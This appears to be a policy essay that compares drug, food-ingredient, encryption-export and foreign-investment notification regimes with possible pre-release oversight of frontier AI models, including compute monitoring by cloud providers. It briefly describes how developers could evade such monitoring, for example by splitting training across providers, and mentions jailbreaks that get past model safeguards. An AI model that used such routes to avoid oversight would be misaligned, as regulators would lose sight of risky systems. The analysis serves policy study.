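In a classification request, a company asks BIS to decide which export category a product belongs in. According to BIS's *License Exception ENC*, a company that files a request for a product in the table's second row can export it immediately to the favored countries and, after 30 days, to all others except a few under much tighter restrictions. The company does not have to wait for a positive answer, so this is also a form of deemed clearance.

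The NSA also takes part. BIS says that the "ENC Encryption Request Coordinator" at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters, reviews all classification requests and the reports that companies file under the exception. The government therefore has technical specialists to examine these products. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director similarly decides which AI models are covered.

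Until 2010, companies had to wait for a 30-day technical review before selling most mass-market encryption abroad. BIS then replaced the review with registration and self-classification, in which the company decides which category its product belongs in. Companies could then sell ordinary products abroad without delay, and officials presumably had more time for unusual ones.

The cost is that officials learn less, and later. The yearly report gives such details as a product's name, model number, manufacturer, export category and general type, according to a copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile. It would tell officials that a product exists but very little about how it works, and the company may have been exporting it for months by then. A company that puts a sensitive product in the wrong category could avoid a review altogether, whether it did so by mistake or on purpose. (Some food companies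 have even more freedom, because they can decide that an ingredient is safe without telling the FDA.)

The rules for drug trials, encryption exports and frontier AI models all include a 30-day period, but it means something quite different in each.

| | What starts the 30 days | Must the company wait? | What happens if the government does nothing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human trial of a drug | The FDA receives the application | Yes | The trial may begin |
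| Encryption products with a waiting period | The company files a classification request | Yes, except for favored countries | The company may export to most countries |
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer gives the government access to its model | No | The developer may release the model |

Under the drug and encryption rules, the company must give the government 30 days. The AI order makes 30 days the maximum, so a developer could offer ten days or none. The FDA can also extend the delay by ordering a hold if it finds a serious problem, but the AI order gives officials no similar power.

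Reviewers can also learn much more in thirty days about some products than about others. An encryption specialist can learn a lot from a description of a product's algorithms and key lengths. Nobody can describe a frontier model's abilities nearly as precisely before testing it. UK AISI's work on Fable 5 suggests that testers may still be making progress against a model's safeguards when it launches.

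### Which features of drug approval does AI lack?

A ban on selling without approval gives a company a strong reason to apply, but a much weaker reason to explain everything it knows. Boeing worked with the FAA for five years to certify the 737 MAX, and FAA engineers still did not understand MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software. An approval requirement for AI would therefore need detailed rules on what developers must disclose, such as all their dangerous-capability tests, not just the ones they choose to publish. It would also need officials with enough time and expertise to notice omissions.

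Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell asked whether approval regulation suits frontier AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as minimum standards for experiments combined with a government license that depends at least partly on the results. They give four reasons for their view that a simple copy of the FDA's system would fit frontier AI badly.

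It is hard to define the product that an AI developer would apply to sell. A pill contains the same compound in every pharmacy, and the FDA approves it for particular uses. Customers use an AI model for thousands of purposes, and its developer can retrain it, change its safeguards or connect it to new tools. It is unclear which of these changes should require a new application.

Carpenter and Ezell also emphasize deep uncertainty about the harms. Researchers can use drug trials to estimate many risks. If none of 3,000 participants has a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate in similar patients is below about 1 in 1,000. The same calculation doesn't work for the misuse of AI, because attackers aren't a random sample of users. They search for the rare prompt that gets past the safeguards, and once one of them finds it, others can copy it.

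Their other two reasons concern who suffers the harm and who causes it. A drug's side effects mostly fall on the people who take it, whereas an AI-assisted cyberattack can hurt people who have never used the model, and the damage can spread. Responsibility for AI is also divided among more parties. One company may train a model, another may modify it and a third may build it into a product, so regulators who approve the original developer's version could miss a danger that someone else adds later.

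Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. They think that better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could help overcome some of these problems. This seems reasonable, since the FDA also gained its present powers over drugs in stages.

*Certified Safe* is more optimistic, partly because it draws mainly on aircraft regulation rather than drug regulation. AI developers, like aircraft manufacturers, design a product, spend heavily to make a testable version, test it, release it and monitor it, so a regulator could step in between these stages. The regulator should also have few applications to review, because only the most capable models pose large-scale risks. But the aircraft comparison relies on engineers knowing what a safe design must do. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that AI still needs a specific and comprehensive list of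 safety requirements, and reliable experiments to show that a model meets them.

Another reason a ban on sale would have less force in AI is that a developer can get a good deal of value from a model without selling it. A drug company normally has to sell a medicine to recover the cost of developing it, so it can't avoid the FDA for long. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including internal deployment, among the main challenges for an approval system, and proposes that developers get the regulator's permission before they start training.

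## What happens where the company decides whether to notify?

Under US food law, many companies decide whether to tell the FDA about a new product. Notification is voluntary for most new food ingredients and for genetically engineered crops. It is mandatory for new ingredients in dietary supplements, but the company judges whether its ingredient counts as new. Crop developers nearly always notify the agency, makers of food ingredients do so perhaps 40 per cent of the time, and supplement companies seem to do so least often, although they are the only group of the three with a legal duty to notify.

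### How a company declares its own ingredient safe

In 1958 Congress required companies to get FDA approval for food additives before selling them, but exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS). People originally took the exemption to mean common ingredients such as vinegar and flour, according to Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026), but companies now use it for much newer substances.

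The company itself decides whether an ingredient qualifies. The safety standard is the same as for an additive, a reasonable certainty of no harm, and the data that establish safety must be public. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *FDA Should Strengthen Its Oversight of Food Ingredients* (2010) that companies usually show that experts agree by collecting scientific reviews, citing a body such as the National Academies, or convening a panel, whose members can be their own staff or experts they pay. The company can then sell the ingredient without telling the FDA.

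Since 1998 companies have been able to notify the FDA voluntarily and get its opinion. By March 2025 the agency had closed 1,215 notices, according to the impact analysis for FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*. It had no questions about 961 of them and found the evidence insufficient in only 23. In the other 231, the company asked the FDA to stop evaluating, which lets it avoid a formal rejection. Some of these companies fix the problem and try again, but Neltner and Maffini (2023), in *Secret GRAS determinations may outnumber those FDA reviews*, complain that too many carry on selling.

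### What the auditors found in 2010

GAO found that the FDA generally knew nothing about ingredients whose makers had not notified it, and officials could not estimate how many there were. One international food company told the auditors that it made about five GRAS decisions a year without notifying anyone, usually for new uses of familiar substances. Another company started selling a purified sweetener from the stevia plant before submitting a notice.

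The FDA announced in 1997 that it would randomly audit companies' evidence, but it never did. It could not have audited the companies that had not notified it, because it did not know who they were. Officials told GAO that these companies did not concern them, because the law makes companies responsible for GRAS decisions. They also said that GRAS substances generally pose little risk. That may well be true of most GRAS substances, but it is hard to know for those that only the manufacturer has examined.

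Officials also can't count on spotting a bad ingredient later, because foods contain many ingredients and reports of illness rarely show which one was responsible. In 2022, hundreds of Americans fell ill after eating a frozen lentil dish that contained tara flour, which is made from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA took until 2024 to conclude that tara flour was an unapproved additive.

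Even so, companies sent the FDA 274 notices between 1998 and 2008. GAO's interviews suggest they did so because a "no questions" letter helps sell ingredients to food manufacturers, which may require or prefer ones the FDA has reviewed.

Makers of flavorings mostly skip the notification program but still keep the FDA informed. Their trade association has a standing panel of academics who review substances without knowing which company submitted them. By 2009 the association had told the FDA about more than 2,600 panel decisions. Its members rely on the panel's reputation to sell their flavorings, much as other companies rely on the FDA's letter.

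GAO recommended that the FDA develop a strategy to require basic information about every GRAS decision. *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020) found that the FDA had dealt with only a few of GAO's criticisms.

### How many ingredients did nobody report?

Estimates vary a lot, partly because some count everything on the market and others count new substances each year. The most widely used figure is 1,000 unreported substances in human food as of January 2011. It is based on interviews with people in the food industry and a review of public notices and reports. It excludes ingredients in common use before 1958 and the flavor association's substances.

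For *Generally Recognized as Secret* (2014), the environmental group NRDC listed companies and the chemicals they sold, then searched public records, company websites and trade journals. It found 275 chemicals from 56 companies that were apparently on sale without notice to the FDA. These examples are better evidence than an interview, but they set only a rough minimum, because a company that doesn't notify the FDA about a chemical may not mention it on its website either.

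The FDA has estimated that companies make 82 GRAS decisions a year about new substances and report 64 of them, leaving 18 unreported. Neltner and Maffini, working with the Environmental Defense Fund, think the unreported number could be as high as 130. They searched companies' marketing claims and found 10 unreported chemicals in eight weeks, a rate of 65 a year. The higher figure must therefore include a further assumption, presumably that their search missed about half. Companies report 78 per cent of new substances on the FDA's numbers, but 33 per cent if 130 go unreported.

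In its 2026 analysis, the FDA assumed that 1,000 to 3,000 unreported substances were on the market in human and animal food. It took the 2011 figure as the minimum and used the midpoint, 2,000, as its main estimate. Companies have submitted 1,309 notices, so on the main estimate they have reported about 40 per cent of GRAS substances, or 30 to 57 per cent across the full range. The range is plausible, because fifteen more years at 18 substances a year would raise the 2011 figure to about 1,270, and at 130 a year to about 2,950. But it is still an assumption, and counting notices slightly overstates the share because companies sometimes submit the same substance twice.

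### The proposal to make GRAS notices compulsory

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the FDA in March 2025 to explore ending GRAS decisions that companies make without notifying the agency. He has said the agency could not tell him how many ingredients are in the food supply (Masterson, *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications*, 2026). The FDA sent a draft rule to the White House budget office on 1 December 2025 (Venable, *New Details Emerge on FDA's GRAS Rulemaking*, 2026) and published its proposal on 11 August 2026.

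The rule was still a proposal in November, and the public comment period was due to close on 9 December 2026. A final rule would take effect 60 days after publication, and companies would then have 18 months to comply, according to National Law Review's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026). Even if the FDA published the final rule in January 2027, companies would have until about September 2028.

A company would have to send the FDA its reasons for considering an ingredient GRAS, unless the agency had already dealt with the same use. It could sell the ingredient before and during the FDA's review, which could take up to 360 days. For ingredients already on the market, companies would have a year to send a shorter filing without the safety data. *A Regulatory Mirage* (Ronholm and Hansen, 2026), written for Consumer Reports, argues that this would leave roughly 1,000 secret substances without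 an adequate safety assessment.

The proposal is also lenient toward companies that ignore it. According to Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), the FDA does not say that failing to notify would by itself make a food unlawful. Kelley Drye's *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) explains that the agency would instead consider the failure when choosing which products to investigate after they go on sale. But the FDA can do this only if it learns that the ingredient is in use.

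It is also unclear whether the FDA can require companies to notify it. In 2010 its officials told GAO that they would have to ask Congress for the authority, but the agency now relies on existing law. Congress could settle the matter, and Akin Gump's *A New Recipe for GRAS?* discusses several reform bills. The FDA also used to argue that compulsory notices would take too much staff time, according to National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026). It now estimates that they would cost companies and the agency a total of about $10.5 million a year. That seems a modest price for a fuller list of what is in food, even if some companies would stay off the list.

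### Genetically engineered crops

In a 1992 policy statement, the FDA invited developers of genetically engineered crops to consult it, and it set out a procedure later that decade. The developer usually meets FDA staff early, then submits a summary of its safety assessment. The summary covers the added genes, the proteins they produce, whether those proteins could be toxic or cause allergies, and how the food differs from the conventional version. When the staff have no more questions, they say so in a letter. The letter is not an approval, and the developer remains legally responsible for the food's safety.

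FDA officials have said that, as far as they know, developers consulted them on all the engineered crops sold as food in the United States. Such a belief is normally weak evidence, as the GRAS estimates show, but it is much stronger here because a developer has to grow a new crop outdoors for years before selling it. The Department of Agriculture regulates field trials of engineered plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates plants that produce their own pesticides. If a developer skipped the FDA, another agency would probably have a record of the crop. This is less certain for some newer gene-edited plants, which have faced lighter review at the Department of Agriculture.

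Crop developers have strong commercial reasons to consult the FDA. Grain companies mix harvests from many farms, so a variety that one buyer refuses can make a whole shipment hard to sell. Major export markets such as the European Union, Japan and China run their own reviews, and a developer would find it awkward to explain to their regulators why it had avoided the FDA.

Lawsuits are another reason to consult the FDA. In 2000 environmental groups found taco shells containing StarLink, an engineered corn that the EPA had allowed only in animal feed. Food companies recalled hundreds of products, and farmers and consumers sued. Syngenta later sold American farmers an engineered corn that had passed US review but that China had not yet approved. China began rejecting shipments in 2013, and Syngenta eventually agreed to pay $1.51 billion to settle claims by farmers and grain businesses. Neither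 case was about a missing FDA consultation, but both show how expensive it can be to sell a crop that some authority has not cleared, which makes a consultation seem inexpensive by comparison.

In January 2001 the FDA proposed requiring developers to notify it at least 120 days before putting an engineered food on the market. It expected developers to make more varied and complicated changes to crops and did not want to depend on their continued cooperation. The FDA never finalized the rule. Because developers were already consulting the agency, the rule would have changed little at first. Its main use would have been against a future developer with less to lose by skipping consultation.

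### The supplement notices that never arrived

Supplement companies have a firmer duty under a 1994 law, which requires them to notify the FDA at least 75 days before selling a supplement with a new dietary ingredient. Broadly, an ingredient is new if it was not on the US market before October 1994. The notice must include evidence that the ingredient is reasonably expected to be safe, but none is required if the ingredient was already present in the food supply. If a company does not send a required notice, the law treats the supplement as adulterated, according to FDA's *Policy Regarding Certain New Dietary Ingredients and Dietary Supplements*, and selling it is illegal.

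In 2022 the FDA estimated that companies had failed to submit more than 4,600 required notices. It had received about 1,200. Steve Tave, then head of the agency's supplement office, had explained the figure at a public meeting in 2019. About 4,000 supplements were on sale in 1994 and at least 50,000 by 2019, so companies had introduced at least 46,000. He assumed that 90 per cent of these did not need a notice, leaving 4,600 that did.

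SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Number of unfiled NDIs is hard to pin down in supplement sector* reports that Tave's figure of 4,600 covered all the notices companies owed, including the 1,100 or so they had already sent. The FDA's 2022 document gives 4,600 as the number still missing, which looks like a mistake. AgencyIQ's *FDA declines hearing request about New Dietary Ingredients enforcement guidance* puts the number missing at about 3,400, which is 4,600 minus the 1,200 received.

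The result depends far more on how many products are assumed to have needed a notice. Tave called his estimate conservative, according to Natural Products Insider's *FDA releases guidance in effort to boost NDI submissions*, and the FDA has said there may be 80,000 or more supplements on sale. The American Herbal Products Association, a trade group, says the FDA lacks evidence for that figure, according to WholeFoods Magazine's *AHPA Submits Comments to FDA on NDI Draft Guidance for Dietary Supplements*. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions, using the 1,200 notices received by 2022.

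| Supplements on sale | Share of new products that needed a notice | Notices owed | Share received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10% | 4,600 | 26% |
| 80,000 | 10% | 7,600 | 16% |
| 50,000 | 5% | 2,300 | 52% |
| 50,000 | 3% | 1,380 | 87% |

The calculation also counts products, although several can share one new ingredient. The FDA is probably right that many notices are missing, but "about a quarter received" is a rough guess.

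Some companies fail to notify unintentionally. In SupplySide Supplement Journal's *FDA ‘enforcement discretion’ on NDIs takes back seat*, industry representatives say companies need clearer guidance on whether an ingredient is new. Covington's *FDA Intends to Exercise Enforcement Discretion for Past-Due NDI Notifications* (2022) adds that the process is complicated and that few notices have succeeded. A company that expects an objection can be better off not notifying. It may also be able to avoid the duty legally by declaring the ingredient generally recognized as safe (GRAS), selling it in ordinary food and then treating it as already part of the food supply.

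In 2022, the FDA proposed a temporary amnesty so that companies could send overdue notices without being punished for the delay. The policy was still a draft in August 2026.

### Does a legal duty make the difference?

| Product | Is notice compulsory? | Share of products reported | Do buyers want the review? | Would officials notice an omission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered crops | No | Nearly all | Yes, strongly | Probably, through other agencies |
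| GRAS ingredients | No, though the FDA has proposed it | About 40%, very uncertain | Some do | Rarely |
| New dietary ingredients | Yes | About a quarter, very uncertain | Little sign of it | Rarely |

Whether notification is voluntary or mandatory is therefore a poor guide to how often companies notify. They seem to do so when their customers want the review and when somebody would notice if they didn't. The voluntary crop consultations meet both conditions, while the mandatory supplement notices appear to meet neither. GRAS ingredients fall in between, because some buyers ask for the FDA's letter but officials seldom discover a missing notice.

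The three cases show that a voluntary system can reach nearly everyone and that a legal duty can fail badly, but they don't establish why. Customer demand and visibility go together in two of the three, so it is hard to tell which matters more. Crops also differ from the other products in ways that could explain the result just as well. A few large companies develop most of the crops, at great expense and over many years, whereas the FDA's estimates imply that about 1,700 firms make GRAS substances. All three cases come mainly from one agency in one country.

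The comparison does not show that legal duties are useless. Supplement companies might have sent even fewer notices without a legal duty, and drug companies rarely try to sell a new medicine without applying for approval. Officials seldom have the information to enforce the supplement rule, and it would probably work better if they had a complete list of products to check.

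## How do regulators find cases that nobody brought to them?

Foreign-investment regulators in the United States and Britain accept voluntary filings for most deals and require filings for the most sensitive ones. They can also call in a deal, which means reviewing it without being asked. Staff in both governments look for unfiled deals and find a handful each year that seem to deserve a review. They rely on traces that deals leave outside the companies involved, and an unreleased AI model leaves far fewer.

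### Why investors file deals voluntarily in the United States

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews foreign investments in American businesses and some real estate for risks to national security. The parties to a deal can file either a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a review of up to 45 days and sometimes an investigation of up to 45 more. If CFIUS finds a risk that no conditions would fix, it can refer the deal to the president, who can block it or order the buyer to sell if the deal is already complete.

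Parties file voluntarily mainly because of that last power. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 explains that a cleared deal has a "safe harbor". Neither the committee nor the president will review it again, except in special circumstances such as a material misstatement by the parties or a serious breach of the conditions. An unfiled deal has no such protection, and US law sets no deadline for challenging it. A buyer that doesn't file saves some time and legal fees but might have to sell the business years later, probably at a bad price.

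Testing with CAISI gives AI developers no comparable safe harbor, and testing before launch did not protect Fable 5 from export controls. A safe harbor would be harder to design for AI, because the facts CFIUS needs about a buyer usually change slowly, while someone can discover a serious jailbreak the day after a model passes its tests.

Congress made some filings compulsory in a 2018 reform. They cover two kinds of deal:

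- certain investments in US businesses that make, design or test "critical technologies", many of which are subject to export controls
- deals in which a buyer with a substantial foreign-government stake acquires a substantial interest in a US business that handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

A party that fails to make a mandatory filing with CFIUS can be fined up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is higher. CFIUS made two formal findings of such failures in 2025.

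CFIUS received 207 notices and 140 declarations that year. At least 51 of the declarations were compulsory, but the report doesn't give a figure for compulsory notices. Some deals appear twice in the 207 because parties withdrew and refiled 37 notices. Of the 140 declarations, CFIUS cleared 92 and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. In another 11, it told the parties it could not reach a conclusion, so they had to choose between filing a notice and going ahead without a safe harbor.

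### How CFIUS looks for unfiled deals

The law also requires CFIUS to have a process for finding deals that nobody filed, which it calls "non-notified" transactions. In 2025 the Treasury case officers who do this work used referrals from other agencies, tips from the public, classified reporting, the press, companies' own disclosures, notifications from Congress and commercial databases.

| Stage of the search in 2025 | Unfiled deals |
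|---|---|
| CFIUS identified the deal as potentially relevant | Thousands |
| CFIUS investigated whether to open an inquiry | 90 |
| The Treasury opened an official inquiry | 62 |
| The Treasury asked the parties to file | 9 |

In two more cases, the parties filed after officials contacted them but before any formal request. The search therefore led to at most about 11 filings, compared with 347 notices and declarations overall. That count understates the search's importance, since CFIUS describes the deals it finds this way as among the most complex it considers. The possibility of being found presumably also persuades some parties to file unprompted, which these figures can't measure.

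It is hard to tell whether 9 is reassuring. Most of the thousands of deals may have been harmless or outside the committee's jurisdiction, or officials may have had time to look properly at only 90. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) reports that inquiries into unfiled deals fell in 2025 and thinks a likely reason was the long government shutdown, which disrupted CFIUS's work for about a month and a half. The shutdown also paused the deadlines for filed deals, but the companies involved had a strong reason to press for an answer when officials returned. Nobody presses for an answer about an unfiled deal, so the search for these deals is probably easy to postpone when staff are short.

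The process took almost two years in one Wyoming case. In June 2022 MineOne, a company with Chinese majority owners, bought land within a mile of an air force base that houses nuclear missiles, and later installed cryptocurrency-mining equipment there. It did not file with CFIUS, which learned of the purchase from a public tip. President Biden ordered the company to sell the land in May 2024. Anyone living nearby could see the site, unlike a model on a developer's servers.

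### Compulsory notice and call-in in Britain

Britain requires many more filings. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which took effect in January 2022, a buyer must notify the government and wait for approval before acquiring certain stakes in a company that works in any of 17 sensitive areas, including defense, energy and AI. The duty applies when the buyer's stake rises above 25 or 50 per cent, or reaches 75 per cent. Unlike many merger rules, the Act sets no minimum turnover. Buyers can also notify the government voluntarily about other deals.

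The AI area covers companies that develop or produce AI for identifying people, objects or events, for advanced robotics or for cybersecurity. The government plans to remove "off-the-shelf" AI from compulsory screening and concentrate on companies that develop or modify advanced systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). It had not put the change before Parliament by September 2026, when Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021* reviewed the Act's first five years. In any case, the Act is about who owns a company, so the owners of a British AI company might need approval to sell a 30 per cent stake, but the company could release a dangerous model without telling anyone.

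Once officials accept a notification, they have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for further assessment. They then have another 30 working days for the assessment, which they can extend by 45, or by more if the buyer agrees.

The government can call in a deal that nobody notified within six months of becoming aware of it, and normally no later than five years after completion. If a buyer completes a deal outside the 17 areas on 1 March 2027 and officials learn of it on 1 June 2029, they have until about the end of November 2029 to call it in. If they first learn of it in April 2032, they are too late. The five-year limit doesn't apply if the buyer was legally required to notify, so a deal in a sensitive area can still be called in after being concealed for more than five years.

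The Act's most unusual penalty is that a deal requiring approval is void if completed without it, so the buyer has not legally acquired the shares. According to UK government guidance, the buyer can ask the government to validate the deal retrospectively. The buyer also risks a fine of up to £10 million or 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to prison for up to five years.

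A rule that unapproved deals are void should encourage compliance even if officials never notice a deal, because a bank lending against the shares, or a later buyer of the company, has a strong reason to check that the original deal was approved. AI has no obvious equivalent. A model works just as well for its users if its release was unlawful, so they have much less reason to check.

### How many unnotified deals does Britain find?

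The UK government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026. Of these, 1,135 were compulsory, 147 were voluntary and 42 were requests for retrospective validation, according to Mondaq's *Insights From The Latest UK National Security And Investment Act Report*. Mondaq's *More Screenings, But Fewer Interventions* separates the call-ins that followed a notification from those that did not.

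| Year to March | Notifications reviewed | Notified deals called in | Unnotified deals called in | Final orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 766 | 55 | 10 | 15 |
| 2024 | 847 | 37 | 4 | 5 |
| 2025 | 1,079 | 49 | 7 | 17 |
| 2026 | 1,220 | 54 | 6 | 9 |

A final order blocks a deal, reverses it, or sets conditions on it. Only one of the nine orders in the latest year stopped a deal outright.

Over the four years, the government called in 222 deals, of which 27, or about 12 per cent, had not been notified. The law firm Bristows says the latest six of these followed "market monitoring". As with CFIUS, the number could be small because few risky deals go unnotified or because officials miss many of those that do. Unnotified call-ins have not grown along with notifications, but there are too few to show a trend.

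There is also little sign that officials catch many buyers who break the rules and keep quiet. Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Linklaters report that the government identified 42 potential offenses of completing a deal without approval in the latest year, down from 60. It imposed no penalties and only asked the parties to show that they had taken steps to avoid a recurrence. There were also 42 applications for retrospective validation, so most or all of the potential offenses may be cases in which the buyer came forward. Imposing no penalties could be sensible, since heavy fines might stop other buyers from coming forward.

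Officials can narrow their search by looking at the buyer. Investors associated with China accounted for 2 per cent of accepted notifications but 30 per cent of call-ins. A government looking for unreleased models could similarly start with the few companies that have enough computing power to train one. That would work fairly well for the leading developers, who are already well known, but it wouldn't show which models they had finished.

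### Which of these methods would find an unreleased model?

A deal involves at least a buyer and a seller, and usually lawyers, lenders and a public company register. Businesses collect and sell information about deals, but nobody sells a comparable list of AI models in training. For one part of its annual report, CFIUS used PitchBook, a financial database that lists each deal's date, the countries and industry involved, and often its value. Even this information was incomplete, and CFIUS could find public values for only three of the 13 relevant deals in that part of the report.

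| How officials find an unfiled deal | Nearest counterpart for an unreleased model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial databases | Records of chip sales and rented computing power | They show how large a training run was, not what the model can do |
| Press reports | Leaks and company announcements | Companies often reveal a model only when they are ready to release it |
| Public tips | Employees and business partners | Few people know about the model, and most have signed confidentiality agreements |
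| Referrals from other agencies | Agencies that buy AI services or track foreign developers | They may see only models that a developer chooses to show them |

Employees are the best informed of these sources because they know what a model can do and how the company is using it. The European Commission already has a secure reporting tool for them. California's SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report certain dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. But reporting a worry based on one's own judgment is much riskier than reporting a clear breach of the law. If a British buyer completes a deal without the required approval, someone at the company can report the breach. American developers have no federal duty to submit their models, so an employee could report only a worry about the model.

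Business partners have less to lose from speaking up than employees do, and officials may take them more seriously. Amazon's call about Fable 5 is an example, although it came after the release. A partner that tests a model early could warn officials sooner. But partners also have commercial interests. One that depends on a developer for access might stay silent, and one that sells a rival model might exaggerate.

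A government could also rely on people placed inside AI companies, such as the embedded experts promised in the White House Accord. They could see a model months before release and learn how staff use it, which no database would show. But they can only watch companies that let them in, so they would not find a developer that officials had never heard of.

### What cloud companies can see

Computing records are the closest thing to a commercial database of deals, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. Many developers rent these chips from cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that these companies should have legal duties as intermediaries between developers and regulators. It gives them four roles:

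- securing AI systems and the infrastructure they run on
- keeping records that give policymakers a better view of AI development
- verifying what customers are doing
- enforcing the rules, by acting against customers who break them.

Record keeping is the cloud provider role most relevant to finding unsubmitted models. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers can use non-confidential information, most of which they already have, to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing the work has used.

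A cloud provider could estimate how much computation a customer has used from its billing and usage records, without reading the customer's code or data, and could alert officials long before the customer's model was ready. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, and gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice. The total is 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 6.9 × 10²³ a day. The customer would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 14 and a half days and California's threshold of 10²⁶ after about 145.

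*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that compute providers, like banks, be required to check who their customers are and report suspicious activity. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that would have applied only to foreign customers. American cloud companies would have had to verify these customers' identities and report when one trained a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule.

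### Where computing records fall short

A large part of the industry doesn't rent its computing power. Google trains its models in its own data centers on chips it designed, and Meta also has huge data centers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* suggests extending the scheme to companies that use their own chips above a set threshold, but says this needs more research. These companies would be reporting on themselves, so regulators would again depend on the developer's honesty. Chip manufacturers' sales records would provide a partial check, because they show roughly how much computing power a company has, but not how the company uses it.

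The providers that do rent out chips have conflicts of interest too. Amazon has a stake in its customer Anthropic and develops its own AI models. Providers would find it harder to protect a customer or make trouble for a competitor if the law required them to report every training run above a threshold than if regulators relied on tips.

A customer could also split its training between providers. If the customer in the example did half with one provider and half with another, each would record 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and neither would see a run above California's threshold. Splitting a single training run is awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but moving a model to another provider between stages of training is much easier. Officials would need to combine the providers' records, and some providers might be abroad, so *Governing Through the Cloud* describes international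 cooperation as essential.

The amount of computing a customer uses is also a poor guide to what the model can do. A company can make someone else's open-weight model much better at hacking with a small fraction of the computing used to train it originally. Training has also become harder to distinguish from use, because developers now do a lot of it by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding good attempts. To a provider, some of that work could look much like a chatbot answering its users. The provider could examine the customer's code or data, but that would expose trade secrets and perhaps personal information. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls the balance between confidentiality and reducing risk a critical challenge.

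Computing records would therefore be most useful for deciding which developers to question. Officials who saw a run of 10²⁶ operations could ask the developer what it was building. In the United States the developer could refuse to answer, so the records would be more useful if officials also had the power to demand information or access.

### Finding a deal late and finding a model late

Investment regulators can act slowly because they can often reverse a deal. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent company, took full control of Britain's Newport Wafer Fab in July 2021. The British government called in the deal for review in May 2022 and in November ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 per cent of the business. An American company completed its purchase of the factory in March 2024, more than two and a half years after Nexperia took control.

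Unwinding a deal can't undo any copying of designs or customer data that a foreign owner may have done before selling. This was a concern when CFIUS pressed the Chinese company Kunlun to sell the dating app Grindr, which holds very sensitive information about its users. Kunlun had owned a majority stake for about four years when it completed the sale in 2020. Deals differ less from AI models when the main danger is the information a buyer can take away.

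The release of a closed model is in some ways easier to reverse than a deal. Anthropic, for example, switched off Fable 5 within hours of the government's letter. A government that discovered such a model late could still stop further use, though it could not undo any damage users had already done.

A power to act after release achieves much less with open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies. Britain's limits of six months and five years would be far too long. To prevent a release, officials would have to find the model and finish at least a quick test before the developer published the weights, and they would need the legal power to make the developer wait.

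## What makes a company submit a product or hold it back?

Officials find few unreported cases by themselves, so most reviews depend on a company deciding that it is better off coming forward. If a company could release a product without review and cares only about money, it submits when

delay cost + (chance of restriction × loss from restriction) < (chance of being found out × total loss if found out)

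The total loss includes fines, lawsuits, lost customers and the cost of withdrawing a product that people already use.

Suppose a review would delay a launch, costing the company $10 million, and the company sees a 10 per cent chance that officials will then impose restrictions costing it another $200 million. Submitting the product would cost $30 million on average (10 + 0.1 × 200). If officials have a 20 per cent chance of finding out about an unsubmitted product, the company submits only if discovery would cost it more than $150 million, because 20 per cent of 150 is 30.

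If the product is more dangerous and the chance of restriction is 50 per cent, submitting costs $110 million, so it is worthwhile only if being caught not submitting would cost the company more than $550 million. The company with the riskier product therefore has the stronger reason not to submit, which is the opposite of what officials want.

| Chance of restriction | Average cost of submitting | Loss needed if the chance of discovery is 20% | Loss needed if it is 60% |
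|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30 million | $150 million | $50 million |
| 30% | $70 million | $350 million | $117 million |
| 50% | $110 million | $550 million | $183 million |

Better detection can therefore substitute for heavier penalties. If the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, fines alone would often be too small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would amount to an expected fine of only $200,000. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover, as in the EU, would reach 150 million only for a company with a turnover of at least 5 billion.

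A dangerous product may also be easier to discover, because it does visible harm. In the example, the riskier product would need a larger penalty than the safer one unless its chance of discovery rose from 20 to at least about 73 per cent. That seems possible for a medicine that quickly makes people ill, but less likely for a model that helps a hacker who keeps its use secret.

The inequality also leaves out any benefit of review. If customers would cancel $40 million of orders for an unreviewed product, the company with the safer product would submit it even if officials had no chance of finding out. The company with the riskier product would still submit it only if discovery would lose the company more than $350 million.

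### When buyers treat silence as bad news

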